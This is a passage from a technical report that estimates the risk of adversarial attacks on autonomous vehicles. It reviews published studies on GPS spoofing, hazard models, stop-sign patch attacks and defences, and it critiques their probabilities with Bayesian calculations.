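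The priors come from two scoring systems. EVITA, a risk method for vehicles, rates the expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment involved in an attack, each from 0 to 3. For a check on the signal's time of arrival, the ratings were 2, 1, 3 and 1. Behfarnia and Eslami divided their sum by the maximum of 12 and used the result, 0.58, as the probability that the check detects a fake signal. The second system, CVSS, scores security weaknesses from 0 to 10, and they divided its scores by 10. Neither calculation is based on tests of how often the check detects a fake signal.

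Each entry in the conditional probability tables is one of four levels, such as 0.995 for "almost sure" and 0.90 for "expected", chosen with guidance from earlier literature. One table combines the time-of-arrival check with a clock check.

| Arrival check (CVSS prior 0.57) | Clock check (CVSS prior 0.34) | Probability that the fake signal gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | Detects | 0.005 |
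| Detects | Misses | 0.05 |
| Misses | Detects | 0.10 |
| Misses | Misses | 0.995 |

The paper describes the last column as successful detection, but the values make sense only if they refer to a successful attack. Weighting each row by its probability gives the attacker a 32% chance of getting past both checks. Using the same table with the EVITA priors of 0.58 and 0.50 lowers that chance to 24% (own calculation from the published inputs).

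The full network gives much smaller probabilities as techniques are added. Behfarnia and Eslami also repeated the calculation with errors of up to 10% in the countermeasures, to allow for noise and faulty hardware.

| Techniques in use | Attack succeeds, EVITA priors | The same with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| + timing check | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| + signal processing | 0.71% | 3.3% |
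| + power monitoring | 0.14% | 1.0% |
| + consistency with other navigation data | 0.04% | 0.42% |
| + a sixth technique | 0.008% | 0.13% |

With all six techniques, 10% errors make a successful attack about 17 times as likely. The same errors also make authentication with a timing check worse than authentication alone, which the paper doesn't explain. The very low figures in the last rows depend on how the network connects the techniques. An attacker skilled enough to defeat one technique may well defeat several. An analyst could represent this with a node for the attacker's skill as a parent of all six techniques. If one attacker in 100 could defeat all six, the success rate would be at least 1%, which is more than 100 times the published result (own calculation; the one-in-100 share is illustrative).

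Behfarnia and Eslami calculate risk by multiplying the success rate by an "impact" of 0.833. Impact takes the place of h, but it is another score. They rate safety and privacy damage as "high" and financial and operational damage as "medium", which adds up to 10 out of 12. If this were a probability of harm, five in six successful spoofing attacks would injure somebody. Their network ends at the GPS receiver and has no node for a crash.

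Comert, Chowdhury and Nicol (2020), in *Assessment of System-Level Cyber Attack Vulnerability for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, follow the effects of an attack further, into traffic, using networks that link vehicles, roadside equipment, traffic signals and a traffic management centre. They took ratings of low, medium or high from earlier literature and converted them to probabilities using CVSS bands. Because the exact probabilities were uncertain, they repeated the calculation with values drawn at random from uniform distributions. The probability that a vehicle's communication unit remained unaffected was about 94%, and ranged from 90% to 99% across the draws. This range shows how much the result varies within the bands, but the choice of bands is itself an assumption.

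They then fed the network's output into traffic simulations. In a platoon (a line of cars that exchange their speeds), false data that altered speeds by an average of 5 km/h raised the average delay by 57%, but only from 0.46 to 0.72 seconds. Larger disturbances raised it to 8.3 seconds and made vehicles stop. The study measured simulated delays, queues and stops, not crashes, so h can't be estimated from it either. In both studies, the researchers assigned every probability about attacks rather than measuring it.

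### Hazards on the road

A missed object often has no consequences, because nothing dangerous is happening at that moment. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) represents this with a state model. The car starts in a state without hazards. When a hazard occurs, the car either perceives it correctly or overlooks it, and an overlooked hazard may be detected late. Each of these states can lead back to normal driving or to an accident, where the model stops. False alarms have a separate state. The car also has a safety monitor, a separate device meant to prevent a crash when other components fail.

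The researchers used drone recordings of German motorways to estimate how often hazards occur. They counted a hazard whenever two vehicles could collide within five seconds if the front one braked and the rear one accelerated. On average, a hazard lasted about four seconds, and the next began about 18 seconds after it ended. They used a second dataset, recorded from a car, to find how long a lidar-based detector overlooks objects. They had no data on the probability that a hazard leads to an accident, so they tried a range of values.

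The researchers assumed exponentially distributed times between events because this allows an exact numerical solution in seconds. The recorded hazards don't fit that distribution well, and the researchers say every distribution they tried would fail a formal test.

The safety monitor affected the accident probability most. If one correctly perceived hazard in a million ends in an accident, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours exceeds 80%, because the car encounters about 1.5 million hazards in that time (own calculation from the measured rates). Overlooking one hazard in 10,000 led to an accident probability of almost 2%. How long the car overlooked a hazard made no visible difference.

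That 2% depends on an assumed probability of about one in 10,000 that an overlooked hazard ends in an accident. This probability is the model's closest equivalent to h, but it is 1,000 times smaller than the illustrative 0.1 in the risk figure. The two values describe different events. Most of the model's hazards are cars following each other closely, which usually resolves itself, whereas h applies once the whole vehicle has already done something wrong. Using the model's probability as h and multiplying it by the success rate of an attack on stop signs would therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

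*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) extends the approach to junctions. Popov (2026) explains in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that the newer model distinguishes junctions from open road, fast from slow driving, and braking from not braking. It counts high-speed accidents as serious and low-speed ones as minor, which brings it a little closer to predicting injuries. The rates of change between driving conditions come from recorded traffic, but the researchers still chose which failure rates to try for perception and the monitor.

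### Adding an attacker

*Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) added an attack process to the hazard model. Attacks arrive at random, and each has a fixed chance of putting the car into a "compromised" state, which lasts until a reset. The table lists the main inputs and their sources.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
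| Frequency and length of hazards | One about 18 seconds after the last; 4.2 seconds long | Fitted to drone recordings |
| Share of hazards overlooked | 5% | Not traceable to a dataset in the earlier study |
| Accident after a correctly perceived hazard | About 1.2 in a million | No data in the earlier study |
| Accident after an overlooked hazard | About 1 in 100,000 | No data in the earlier study |
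| Attacks | 0.1 per hour | Assumed |
| Success per attack | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Resets | 0.0001 per hour, or one in 10,000 hours | Assumed |

We converted the two accident rates into probabilities per hazard. Kosari and colleagues state that the rate and success of attacks are "not based on any empirical data".

They tested five weaknesses that an attack could exploit. Two affect perception, making the car overlook ten times as many hazards or take 1,000 times as long to notice the ones it has overlooked. The other three make the safety monitor fail ten times as often on hazards that the car has perceived correctly, overlooked or detected late, respectively. The baseline probability of an accident after 100 hours of driving was 0.42%. It rose to 14% when the monitor failed more often on correctly perceived hazards, but hardly changed when the attack exploited any one of the other four weaknesses.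 When the attack exploited all five at once, the probability exceeded 90%.

Both of the high figures depend on the assumed attack rate. With 0.1 attacks per hour and a 0.5 chance of success, successful attacks arrive at a rate of 0.05 per hour, so the chance of at least one in 100 hours is:

1 − e^(−0.05 × 100) = 99.3%

At 0.0001 attacks per hour, the probability that the car is compromised during the 100 hours would be 0.5%. The car would spend an average of 15 minutes in the compromised state, compared with about 80 hours in the published runs. The weakened monitor would add only about 0.04 percentage points to the accident probability (own calculation from the published inputs and results). The published results therefore apply to a car that is almost certain to be compromised.

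At a motorway speed of 115 km/h, 0.1 attacks per hour is roughly 1,400 attempts per million miles, or 14,000 times the illustrative attempt rate λ. Even 0.0001 per hour would be 1.4 per million miles (own calculations).

The model's long compromised state suits malicious software better than a perception attack such as a poster, which a car passes within seconds. If each successful attack lasted ten seconds, the five expected in 100 hours would affect the car for less than a minute in total, so the model would overstate how long poster attacks last. It would also understate how dangerous each second of an attack is, because it assumes that hazards occur independently of attacks, while somebody who hides a stop sign at a busy junction creates the hazard and the perception error together.

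### A baseline with too few accidents

In the published baseline, which Kosari and colleagues describe as a run with attacks disabled, the accident probability reaches 0.42% in the first 100 hours and then grows about 100 times more slowly, by about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is odd because the car's condition never changes without attacks, so accidents should keep occurring at a steady rate. The discrepancy affects the comparison between weaknesses.

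The description of the experiments suggests a reason. Each weakness has a scale parameter that multiplies a rate or probability once the car is compromised. The researchers write that they set all the parameters to 0 at the start and then activated them one at a time. Multiplying a rate by 0 removes it, rather than leaving it unchanged as multiplying by 1 would, so a successful attack would make the car almost immune to accidents.

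We tested this explanation with a simple model in which accidents occur at a constant rate until the car is compromised and not at all afterwards. We used the published attack, success and reset rates, and fitted only the accident rate before compromise (2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour).

| Hours of driving | Published baseline | No accidents after compromise | No attacks at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42% | 0.42% | 2.1% |
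| 6,100 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 72% |
| 9,100 | 0.79% | 0.79% | 85% |

The simple model matches all ten published baseline values with a relative error of at most about 0.1%. A comparison with the earlier hazard model supports the same conclusion. Popov and colleagues found an accident probability above 80% after 9,100 hours when they assumed that one in a million correctly perceived hazards led to an accident. Kosari and colleagues assumed a slightly higher rate, yet their baseline accident probability after the same time is below 1%.

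We inferred this from the printed figures, and the original model files could show another cause. If we are right, the ranking of the weaknesses is in doubt. When an attack made the car overlook ten times as many hazards, the parameters that turn an overlooked hazard into an accident would have been switched off, so the attack could not cause harm. The jump from near zero for most single weaknesses to over 90% for all five would also be partly an artefact, because only the combined run had every route to an accident switched on.

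A rough recalculation for this report, with multipliers of 1, suggests that overlooking ten times as many hazards would raise a compromised car's hourly accident rate by a factor of about 3.5. Weakening the monitor's response to correctly perceived hazards would raise it by a factor of about seven. The recalculation uses the published inputs and treats accident and recovery as competing outcomes of each hazard. The monitor would still matter most, as it did in the earlier model without attacks, but attacks on perception would no longer look negligible.

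Another problem with the combined run is that a 1,000-fold extension would increase the time an overlooked hazard goes unnoticed from the normal 3.6 seconds to an hour, although the hazards last only about four seconds. Kosari and colleagues are still right that analysing one failure at a time is unsuitable for attacks, because an attacker can choose to disable two components that would rarely fail together by accident.

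### Drives in a simulator

State models treat a missed hazard as a single event with a fixed chance of leading to an accident. A simulator can reproduce the drive, including when the car brakes. Quadri (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking for the Analysis of Attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, combines the two approaches for a platoon of vehicles by injecting attacks into a formal model and studying the model's behaviour under uncertainty.

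Molina-Markham and colleagues ran their stop-sign experiments with PARAPET, a tool that describes the attacker with a generative program, meaning one that makes random choices with known probabilities. Each run produces one disturbance, defined by the strength of the adversarial pattern and the sign's height and three angles of tilt. The probabilities of the program's choices form a prior over disturbances. PARAPET then simulates the drive and calculates a posterior probability that the planner does something unsafe.

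To get an overall fault probability, an analyst can draw many disturbances from the prior, simulate each one and count the share of drives with a planner fault. This averages the fault probability over everything the attacker might try:

P(fault) = sum over all disturbances x of P(x) × P(fault | x)

PARAPET instead searches for the worst disturbances. It scores a disturbance highest if the car misses the sign and the protection raises no alert, lower if the alert comes too late for safe braking, and lower still if the disturbance only causes an unnecessary alert. It deducts points for conspicuous disturbances. After each simulation, an optimisation method uses the scores so far to choose the next disturbance.

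A search of this kind finds faults faster than random draws, so the share of its runs that end in a fault overstates P(fault). Suppose that attackers would use a certain pattern 1% of the time and that it causes a fault in 40% of the runs that use it. If the search spends half its runs on this pattern, the pattern causes faults in 20% of all runs but contributes only 0.4 percentage points to P(fault) (own calculation; illustrative inputs). To correct for this, the analyst has to weight each run by how often the prior would have produced it, relative to how often the search does.

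If the 150 fault-free iterations of the published search had been independent draws from the assumed prior over disturbances, a uniform Beta prior on P(fault) would give a 95% probability that P(fault) is below 2%. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 fault-free runs, or more than three years of computing at one hour per run (own calculation). Even then, the result would hold only for the assumed prior over disturbances, which the researchers chose without basing it on observed attackers.

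The group also repeated three of the simulated disturbances with a real vehicle in a car park. The real tests ranked them in the same order as the simulator, but the scores differed. In one case, the score was 0.68 in simulation and 0.82 in reality. Three disturbances would fall into the same order by chance one time in six (own calculation), so these tests are weak evidence that the simulator can supply probabilities.

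Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, show that random sampling can easily miss dangerous errors. They built a statistical model of the mistakes a modern camera and lidar detector makes, and adjusted their driving software until 100 random samples caused no collision in any of five scenarios. They then searched for errors that would cause a collision. In a left turn across traffic, the car collided after a single missed detection out of 384, combined with position errors averaging 12 centimetres. Most of the errors they found scored better on the usual measures of detection quality than 99% of the detector's results on real recordings.

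These errors were also fairly likely under the statistical model. But small random changes to them usually prevented the collision, so each dangerous combination occupies only a tiny part of the range of possible errors. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that nobody can in practice compute the total probability of all such combinations, and that they cannot show whether it exceeds a safety limit. They also inserted the errors directly into the planner's input, so they did not test whether a poster or a laser could produce the same sequence of errors. The chance that an attack produces it is part of the success probability s.

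### Estimating the harm probability

A wrong manoeuvre leads to an injury only if somebody is in the way, a collision follows, and the collision injures someone. Traffic counts can be used to estimate the probability that somebody is in the way, provided that they come from the kind of place an attacker would choose. Simulators can help most with the probability of a collision, which can be estimated from simulated or staged drives, but only if the other road users react realistically. In the simulations by Sadeghi and colleagues, the other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the self-driving car did, which the researchers considered acceptable because their scenarios involved little interaction. The probability that a collision injures someone can be estimated from ordinary crash records, matched for speed and type of collision.

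Simulated drives are easy to run in large numbers, but treating each one as a real trial would make h look far more certain than it is. Suppose a simulator produces 40 injury crashes in 1,000 cases of a car running a stop sign. With a uniform prior, the mean for h is 4.1%. An analyst who doubts the simulator could count each run as one hundredth of a trial. The data would then amount to 0.4 crashes in 10 trials, and the mean would be 12% (own calculation; illustrative data). The discount nearly triples the estimate, and no experiment so far has established how large it should be.

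The value of h also depends on the type of attack. A false stop sign mainly endangers the people behind the car. If a vehicle is following closely 30% of the time, fails to stop in 5% of those cases, and injures someone in 20% of the resulting collisions, h is 0.3%, one thirteenth of the 3.9% for the hidden sign at the quieter junction. But if we take the success rates measured on commercial cars, 97% for false signs and 6.67% for hidden ones, as rough values for s, the chance that one attempt injures somebody is similar, at 0.29% for the false sign and 0.26% for the hidden one (own calculation; measured success rates, illustrative harm probabilities).

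## How much a defence lowers the risk

A manufacturer can protect a car with a detector that raises an alarm, software that cleans the camera image, or a model trained on examples of attacks. The effectiveness d of such a defence follows from the success rates with and without it:

d = 1 − (success rate with the defence) / (success rate without it)

If a defence cuts the success rate from 40% to 10%, d is 75%. A negative d means that the defence helps the attacker.

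### Two small sets of trials

Estimating d takes one set of trials without the defence and another with it. Each set gives a Beta posterior for its success rate. Repeated random draws from the two posteriors give a distribution for d, as they do for R. The table shows the results for uniform priors (own calculation). The 2 in 30 comes from the tests on commercial cars, and the other counts are illustrative.

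| Successes without the defence | Successes with it | Raw estimate of d | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 75% | 66% | 23% to 92% |
| 80 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 75% | 74% | 63% to 83% |
| 2 in 30 | 0 in 30 | 100% | 52% | −128% to 99% |

In the last row, the trials narrow down both success rates fairly well, to between 2% and 21% without the defence and between 0.1% and 11% with it. But the range for d still runs from a nearly perfect defence to one that more than doubles the attacker's chances. The probability that d is below zero, meaning that the defence helps the attacker, is 12%.

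The ratio is so uncertain because it depends on the relative error of each rate. If the success rate is p in n trials without the defence and q in m trials with it, the variance of the logarithm of q / p is roughly:

(1 − p) / (n × p) + (1 − q) / (m × q)

The products n × p and m × q are the numbers of successes, so d stays uncertain when there are few successes, however many trials are run. In the first row of the table, the two terms are 0.025 and 0.4, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only two successes against the defence. For the same reason, an attack that rarely works on an undefended car is a poor test of a defence.

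An analyst who has tested the defended car may not need d, because the success rate with the defence can go straight into R. Multiplying separate estimates of s and 1 − d can introduce an error, because both depend on the same uncertain undefended rate. In the last row, their means are 9.4% and 48%, which multiply to 4.5%, but the mean success rate with the defence is only 3.1%. A simulation has to use the same draw of the undefended rate in both estimates to avoid this error. The main use of d is to apply a defence's measured effect to a different car or attack.

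### Cleaning images and retraining models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared defences on two tasks in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. The detection model YOLOv8 had to find stop signs in photographs, and the model used by OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, had to estimate the distance to the car in front. The values of d in the table are this report's own calculations from the share of stop signs missed, based on the measured detection rates. The FGSM attack slightly changes every pixel of the digital image, and the RP2 attack imitates stickers on the sign.

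| Defence | Signs missed, FGSM | d | Signs missed, RP2 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | | 16.2% | |
| Blurring the image | 25.0% | 36% | 16.4% | −1% |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 29.5% | 24% | 18.7% | −15% |
| Retraining on a mix of attacks | 4.8% | 88% | 11.0% | 32% |
| Restoring the image with a diffusion model | 6.0% | 85% | 10.1% | 38% |

The defences did much worse in the RP2 columns, which are more relevant to perception attacks because an attacker without access to the car's computers cannot use FGSM. These are component-level results, and the model would have missed some signs even without an attack.

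The results also depend heavily on the attacks used in training. The researchers tried contrastive learning, which trains a model to treat altered copies of an image as similar. Models retrained this way on different attacks missed between 0% and 21% of signs under RP2, so d ranged from 100% to −27%. Another model, retrained only on RP2 examples, missed 45.5% of signs in images with random noise, up from 36.9% before retraining. A prior that rules out negative values of d would therefore be hard to justify.

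On the distance task, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres when the car in front was within 20 metres. Retraining on a mix of attacks reduced the error to 6 metres, and the diffusion model reduced it to 5. But when the images contained random noise, the retrained model underestimated distances of 60 to 80 metres by an average of 43 metres, which could make a car brake for no reason. The diffusion model took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 metres. A different defence, described in *AdROD* (2026), limits computing time by running several models only after the car has missed a stop sign in three consecutive frames.

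Chen and colleagues prepared the attacks in advance, so no attacker adapted to the defences. *Securing the Lane* (2025) compared similar defences against patch attacks on lane detection in a driving simulator. Adding random noise and training on attacks significantly reduced the attack success rate without reducing accuracy, while blurring performed worse than expected. The study's summary does not mention an adaptive attacker.

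### Detecting manipulated images and vehicles

The detector Sahu and colleagues proposed for end-to-end driving models checks whether the overlapping views of three cameras agree with each other and with the previous frame. In simulation, it flagged all 2,670 attacked samples and none of the 1,780 clean ones.

Despite those results, d may be below 100%, because the detector had trained on the same three types of attack, although on a different route. Sahu and colleagues also tested a statistical method that looks for unusual images without training on attacks. It recognised every image with artificial blur and none with ghost objects. The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that adapting to it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which is plausible but untested. The car also has to respond safely after an alarm, and they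 leave a backup controller for future work.

Vehicles that share sensor data to see around obstacles face another risk, because one of them may send manipulated data. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian method for identifying such vehicles. It compares the objects detected in each frame with those in the previous one. The similarity is normally about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but rarely exceeds 0.3 under attack. If the similarity falls below 0.35, the method splits the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's data separately.

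If k vehicles are malicious, a random group contains none of them with a probability of about 1 / 2^k. The share of checks passed, η, therefore gives an estimate of k:

k ≈ log₂(1 / η)

If a quarter of the checks pass, the estimate is two malicious vehicles. The software then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each vehicle is to be honest, and excludes the k vehicles with the lowest values:

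P(honest | attack) = P(attack | honest) × P(honest) / P(attack)

The prior P(honest) is a weighted average of the vehicle's previous posterior (35%) and the share of checks it has passed (65%). The same check results also determine the likelihood, so the method counts the evidence twice. With five vehicles, one that passes its first two checks gets a value of 1.17, above the maximum of 1 for a probability (own calculation from the published formula and weights). The values can still rank the vehicles, but they should not be used as probabilities in a risk estimate.

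In the tests, the ranking identified every malicious vehicle and recovered 79% to 87% of the detection precision lost to the attacks. When two of five vehicles were malicious, it misclassified 6% of the honest ones. The attacks targeted the perception model and were not designed to evade the screening. Yu and colleagues argue that data similar enough to pass the screening would do little harm. The method also assumes that the first frame is correct, so an attack already under way at that point could corrupt the reference.

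Small changes may not be harmless. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), another defence for shared perception detected 14% to 73% of attacks aimed at perception, but only 5% to 13% of attacks that used small shifts to distort the car's predictions about traffic.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker can use every attack in the test, as well as new ones designed around the defence. The attacker's best option is therefore at least as good as the best fixed attack, so the true d against a fixed set of attacks is an upper limit on d against an equally well-equipped adaptive attacker. A small test can still underestimate this limit by chance.

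Even an attacker who only chooses among existing patches can greatly reduce a defence's benefit. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against 94 types of patch. They measured how well models detected pedestrians using average precision, a score from 0 to 100. For the model YOLO v2, the score under attack was 22 without a defence. A defence called SAC raised it to 52 on average, but only to 29 in the worst case. Another defence, NutNet, raised it to 69 on average and 65 in the worst case, so NutNet's average is a much better guide than SAC's to what an attacker could achieve.

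Zheng and colleagues designed attacks around the defences and could substantially bypass most of them, including SAC. PAD withstood the attacks but took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving. In tests with printed patches, the defences did worst when the camera faced the patch almost directly, as it often would on the road.

A risk model can include adaptation as a separate factor. Let L be the share of a defence's measured effectiveness that is lost when the attacker adapts, and let a be the share of attackers who do so. Then:

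d = d(fixed attacks) × (1 − a × L)

The table shows how many otherwise successful attacks get past a defence that stopped 90% of fixed attacks (own calculation; illustrative inputs).

| Prior mean for L | Half of attackers adapt | All attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 19% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 55% |
| 80% | 46% | 82% |

The estimate from the fixed tests alone would be 10%. More tests of this kind would make the 90% more certain but wouldn't change the differences between the rows, because these tests provide no information about L.

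Few measurements are available for setting a prior for L. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) presents a separate model that checks detected lane lines. It detected 96% of attacks that ignored the check and 90% of attacks adapted to it, a loss of 6%. For the defence in shared perception, comparing the two ranges at their lower and upper ends gives losses of 64% and 82% (own calculation from measured detection rates), although the attacks also differed in aim. Because these results vary so widely, a uniform prior for L is reasonable, and a narrow one would need evidence from the particular defence.

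The value of a depends on what attackers know, so d can fall as they learn about a secret defence, even if the car doesn't change.

### Defences that fail together

Suppose a car has two defences, each of which lets 10% of attacks through. If they fail independently, 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, the second defence adds nothing and 10% get through. For anything in between, let ρ be the correlation between their failures:

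share that gets through = 0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

The remaining risk is 1.9% under a prior for ρ with a mean of 0.1, 5.5% under a uniform prior, and 9.1% under a prior with a mean of 0.9. The highest estimate is almost five times the lowest, although all three analysts agree on how well each defence works (own calculation; illustrative inputs).

Adding more defences does not remove the risk from a weakness they all share. If each defence lets 10% of attacks through, 20% of those exploit a weakness common to all the defences, and failures are otherwise independent, then two defences let 2.8% of attacks through and three let 2.1% through. Adding more cannot lower this below 2% (own calculation; illustrative inputs).

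To measure the overlap, researchers can test the second defence on the attacks that got past the first. This requires many attacks. If 10 of 100 get past the first defence and one of those also gets past the second, a uniform prior gives a 95% interval of 2% to 41% for the second defence's failure rate on such attacks. If the first defence's failure rate is exactly 10%, the corresponding interval for the share of all attacks that get past both is 0.2% to 4.1% (own calculation; illustrative data).

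Sensor fusion is often treated as a defence of this kind, because an attacker who deceives the camera may not deceive the lidar. Lidar might correct 95% of the attacks that affect only the camera. But if 30% of all attacks affect both sensors or the way the car combines them, and lidar can't correct any of these, then d, its effectiveness across all attacks, is 67%. With a uniform prior on that share, the mean of d is 48% (own calculation; illustrative inputs).

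Two studies suggest that the share may be considerable. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes laser interference that reduces recognition accuracy and also disrupts the fusion of camera and lidar data. In simulations by Sahu and colleagues, driving scores collapsed even though the attack affected only the cameras. An intact second sensor helps only if the software gives it enough weight when the first one is wrong. The overlap also depends on the target, since lidar can confirm that a pedestrian is there but is of little use for reading a speed limit.

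### When most alarms are false

Suppose that one in a million encounters with an object or scene involves an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal encounters. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = 0.000001 × 0.99 / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

In 100 million encounters that included 100 attacks, the detector would catch 99 of the attacks and raise about a million false alarms, so about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. If one encounter in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 100 would be real. If one in 100 were, half the alarms would be real. At an attempt rate λ of 0.1 per million miles and ten encounters per mile, about one alarm in a million would be real (own calculation; illustrative inputs).

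As long as attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real is nearly proportional to the estimated attempt rate, λ. After 90 million miles without an attempt, the two Gamma priors gave estimates of λ that differed ninefold, so the estimated share of real alarms would also differ about ninefold. Local information can matter more than either prior. For example, once an operator has found an adversarial poster at a junction, an alarm from the next car there is probably real.

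False alarms can also hurt people. Suppose that the car brakes hard at every alarm, that braking always prevents the attack from causing harm, and that one needless stop in 333 (0.3%) injures someone. The table compares the effects per million encounters, with s at 0.2 and h at 0.1 (own calculation; illustrative inputs).

| Effect of the detector | Number of events | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
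| Attacks caught | 0.99 | 0.02 prevented |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 30 caused |

The detector would cause about 1,500 times as many injury crashes as it prevents, despite stopping 99% of attacks. It would break even if it raised a false alarm in only about one in 150,000 encounters. It would also prevent more injury crashes than it causes if the car responded more gently, for example by slowing gradually, and fewer than one in 500,000 false alarms injured someone. The risk figure R includes only crashes caused by attacks, so an analyst comparing defences has to add the crashes caused by false alarms separately.

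A test with no false alarms is good evidence of a low false-alarm rate only if the test is large enough. The test by Sahu and colleagues had none in 1,780 clean samples, which, with a uniform prior, gives a 95% upper bound of 0.17% on the false-alarm rate. At 20 checks per second, a rate that high would produce about 120 false alarms per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 150,000 would take about 450,000 independent clean samples without an alarm (own calculation from measured counts and the illustrative break-even rate).

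Overall accuracy can't replace these rates, because it can be high even when a detector misses every attack. In the example above, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9999% accurate. Vanderbilt University reports an accuracy above 90% for a detector of laser attacks, but these rates can't be worked out from that figure alone.

Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% if false alarms were independent. But an unusual advertisement that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another in the next frame, so the real improvement could be much smaller. Caution can also cause delays. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's better performance under attack to its safety controller, which also explains why it ran out of time when it wasn't under attack.

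### Choosing a model by expected damage

A detector's average detection rate can also be misleading if the detector mostly catches attacks that would have failed anyway. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks would succeed, and a detector catches only 10 of those but all 80 of the others. Its detection rate is 90%, but d is at most 50% (own calculation; illustrative data).

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this problem by measuring detection only among successful attacks:

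probability of damage = P(success) × P(not detected | success)

The expected damage is the probability of damage multiplied by its cost. They assume the cost is the same for every model, so an operator can choose the model with the lowest probability of damage. In the notation of the risk figure, the operator compares s × (1 − d) across models and holds h constant.

To estimate the probability that an attack fools the model and goes undetected, the researchers run several attacks on each test image and keep the smallest change that makes the model err. A separate curve gives the probability that a change of that size goes undetected. The estimate is the average of these probabilities over all images, counting zero where no attack succeeded. If the smallest successful changes to two images had a 90% and a 20% chance of going undetected and every attack on a third image failed, the estimate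 would be (0.9 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 37% (own calculation; illustrative inputs). An operator can estimate the curve once, for example with a Bayesian model fitted to human judgements, and reuse it for every model under consideration.

Klemenc and Trittenbach tried this with 200 small photographs and four image classifiers. They compared it with the usual success rates, which count only attacks below a fixed size. They measured size as the largest change to any pixel, on a scale of 255 steps.

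| Model | Probability of damage | Success rate, changes up to 2 steps | Success rate, changes up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The ranking of the two middle models depends on the size limit, which Klemenc and Trittenbach consider arbitrary. Their method replaces the limit with a gradual change in the chance of detection. But it does not settle the ranking here, because a difference of 0.01 is too small to mean much with 200 images.

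The values are also only relative. Klemenc and Trittenbach had no data on detection, so they derived the curve from the average vulnerability of the four models. Adding a fifth model would therefore change every result. For a car, the curve would have to come from tests of its own detectors. The size of a digital change would be a poor measure for a poster, which can be large and still look harmless. The simulated attacker tries to keep changes small but doesn't know how the detector works, so the method needs an extra allowance for attackers who adapt to the detector.

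### Adding detection to risk scores

The usual risk scores under ISO/SAE 21434 leave out whether the car would detect the attack. ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, propose adding a measured factor to one of the standard's formulas, 1 + I × F:

R_det = 1 + I × F × E

Here I is the impact score, F is the feasibility score, and E is 1 minus the highest alarm rate of any monitor during the attack. If I × F is 4, the standard score is 5. A monitor that raises an alarm for 90% of the attacked samples lowers it to 1.4 (own calculation; illustrative inputs). Ud din and Ahmed developed the formula for attacks on a vehicle's internal network, but it could also apply to perception.

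The formula at least replaces one judgement with a measurement. Other scoring systems rate defences without measuring how many attacks they stop. For example, *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, scores 30 defences on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and use of resources. These scores can help an engineer choose which defences to test, but they cannot be used as d.

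E also differs from 1 − d because it counts samples, whereas d counts attacks. A monitor that raises an alarm for a third of the samples gives an E of 0.67, although it might detect every attack within a second. Whether that prevents a crash depends on how quickly the car can respond. E uses only the best monitor, so it ignores what the others add. If two monitors each detect 60% of samples independently, together they detect 84%, but E stays at 0.4 (own calculation; illustrative inputs). R_det doesn't include the false-alarm rate, so an overly sensitive monitor can lower the score while making the car more dangerous. Ud din and Ahmed limit this problem in their comparison by setting every monitor to a false-alarm rate of 1%, but 1% per sample would be far too high for a car that brakes at every alarm.

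## Which assumptions drive the risk figure

A manufacturer that has tested a defence still has to decide whether to study attacks on more cars, the crashes that follow, or the people who might attack. The choice depends on which of the four factors adds most to the uncertainty in R. A sensitivity analysis divides the uncertainty in a result among the inputs, while an uncertainty analysis only measures how large it is. Researchers often confuse the two, according to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017).

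### A complete example

The table gives an illustrative distribution for each factor. The range for s comes from updating a uniform prior with the measured 2 successes in 30. The other three ranges are assumptions.

| Factor | Median | 90% range | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate λ, per million miles | 0.1 | 0.001 to 10 | 4 |
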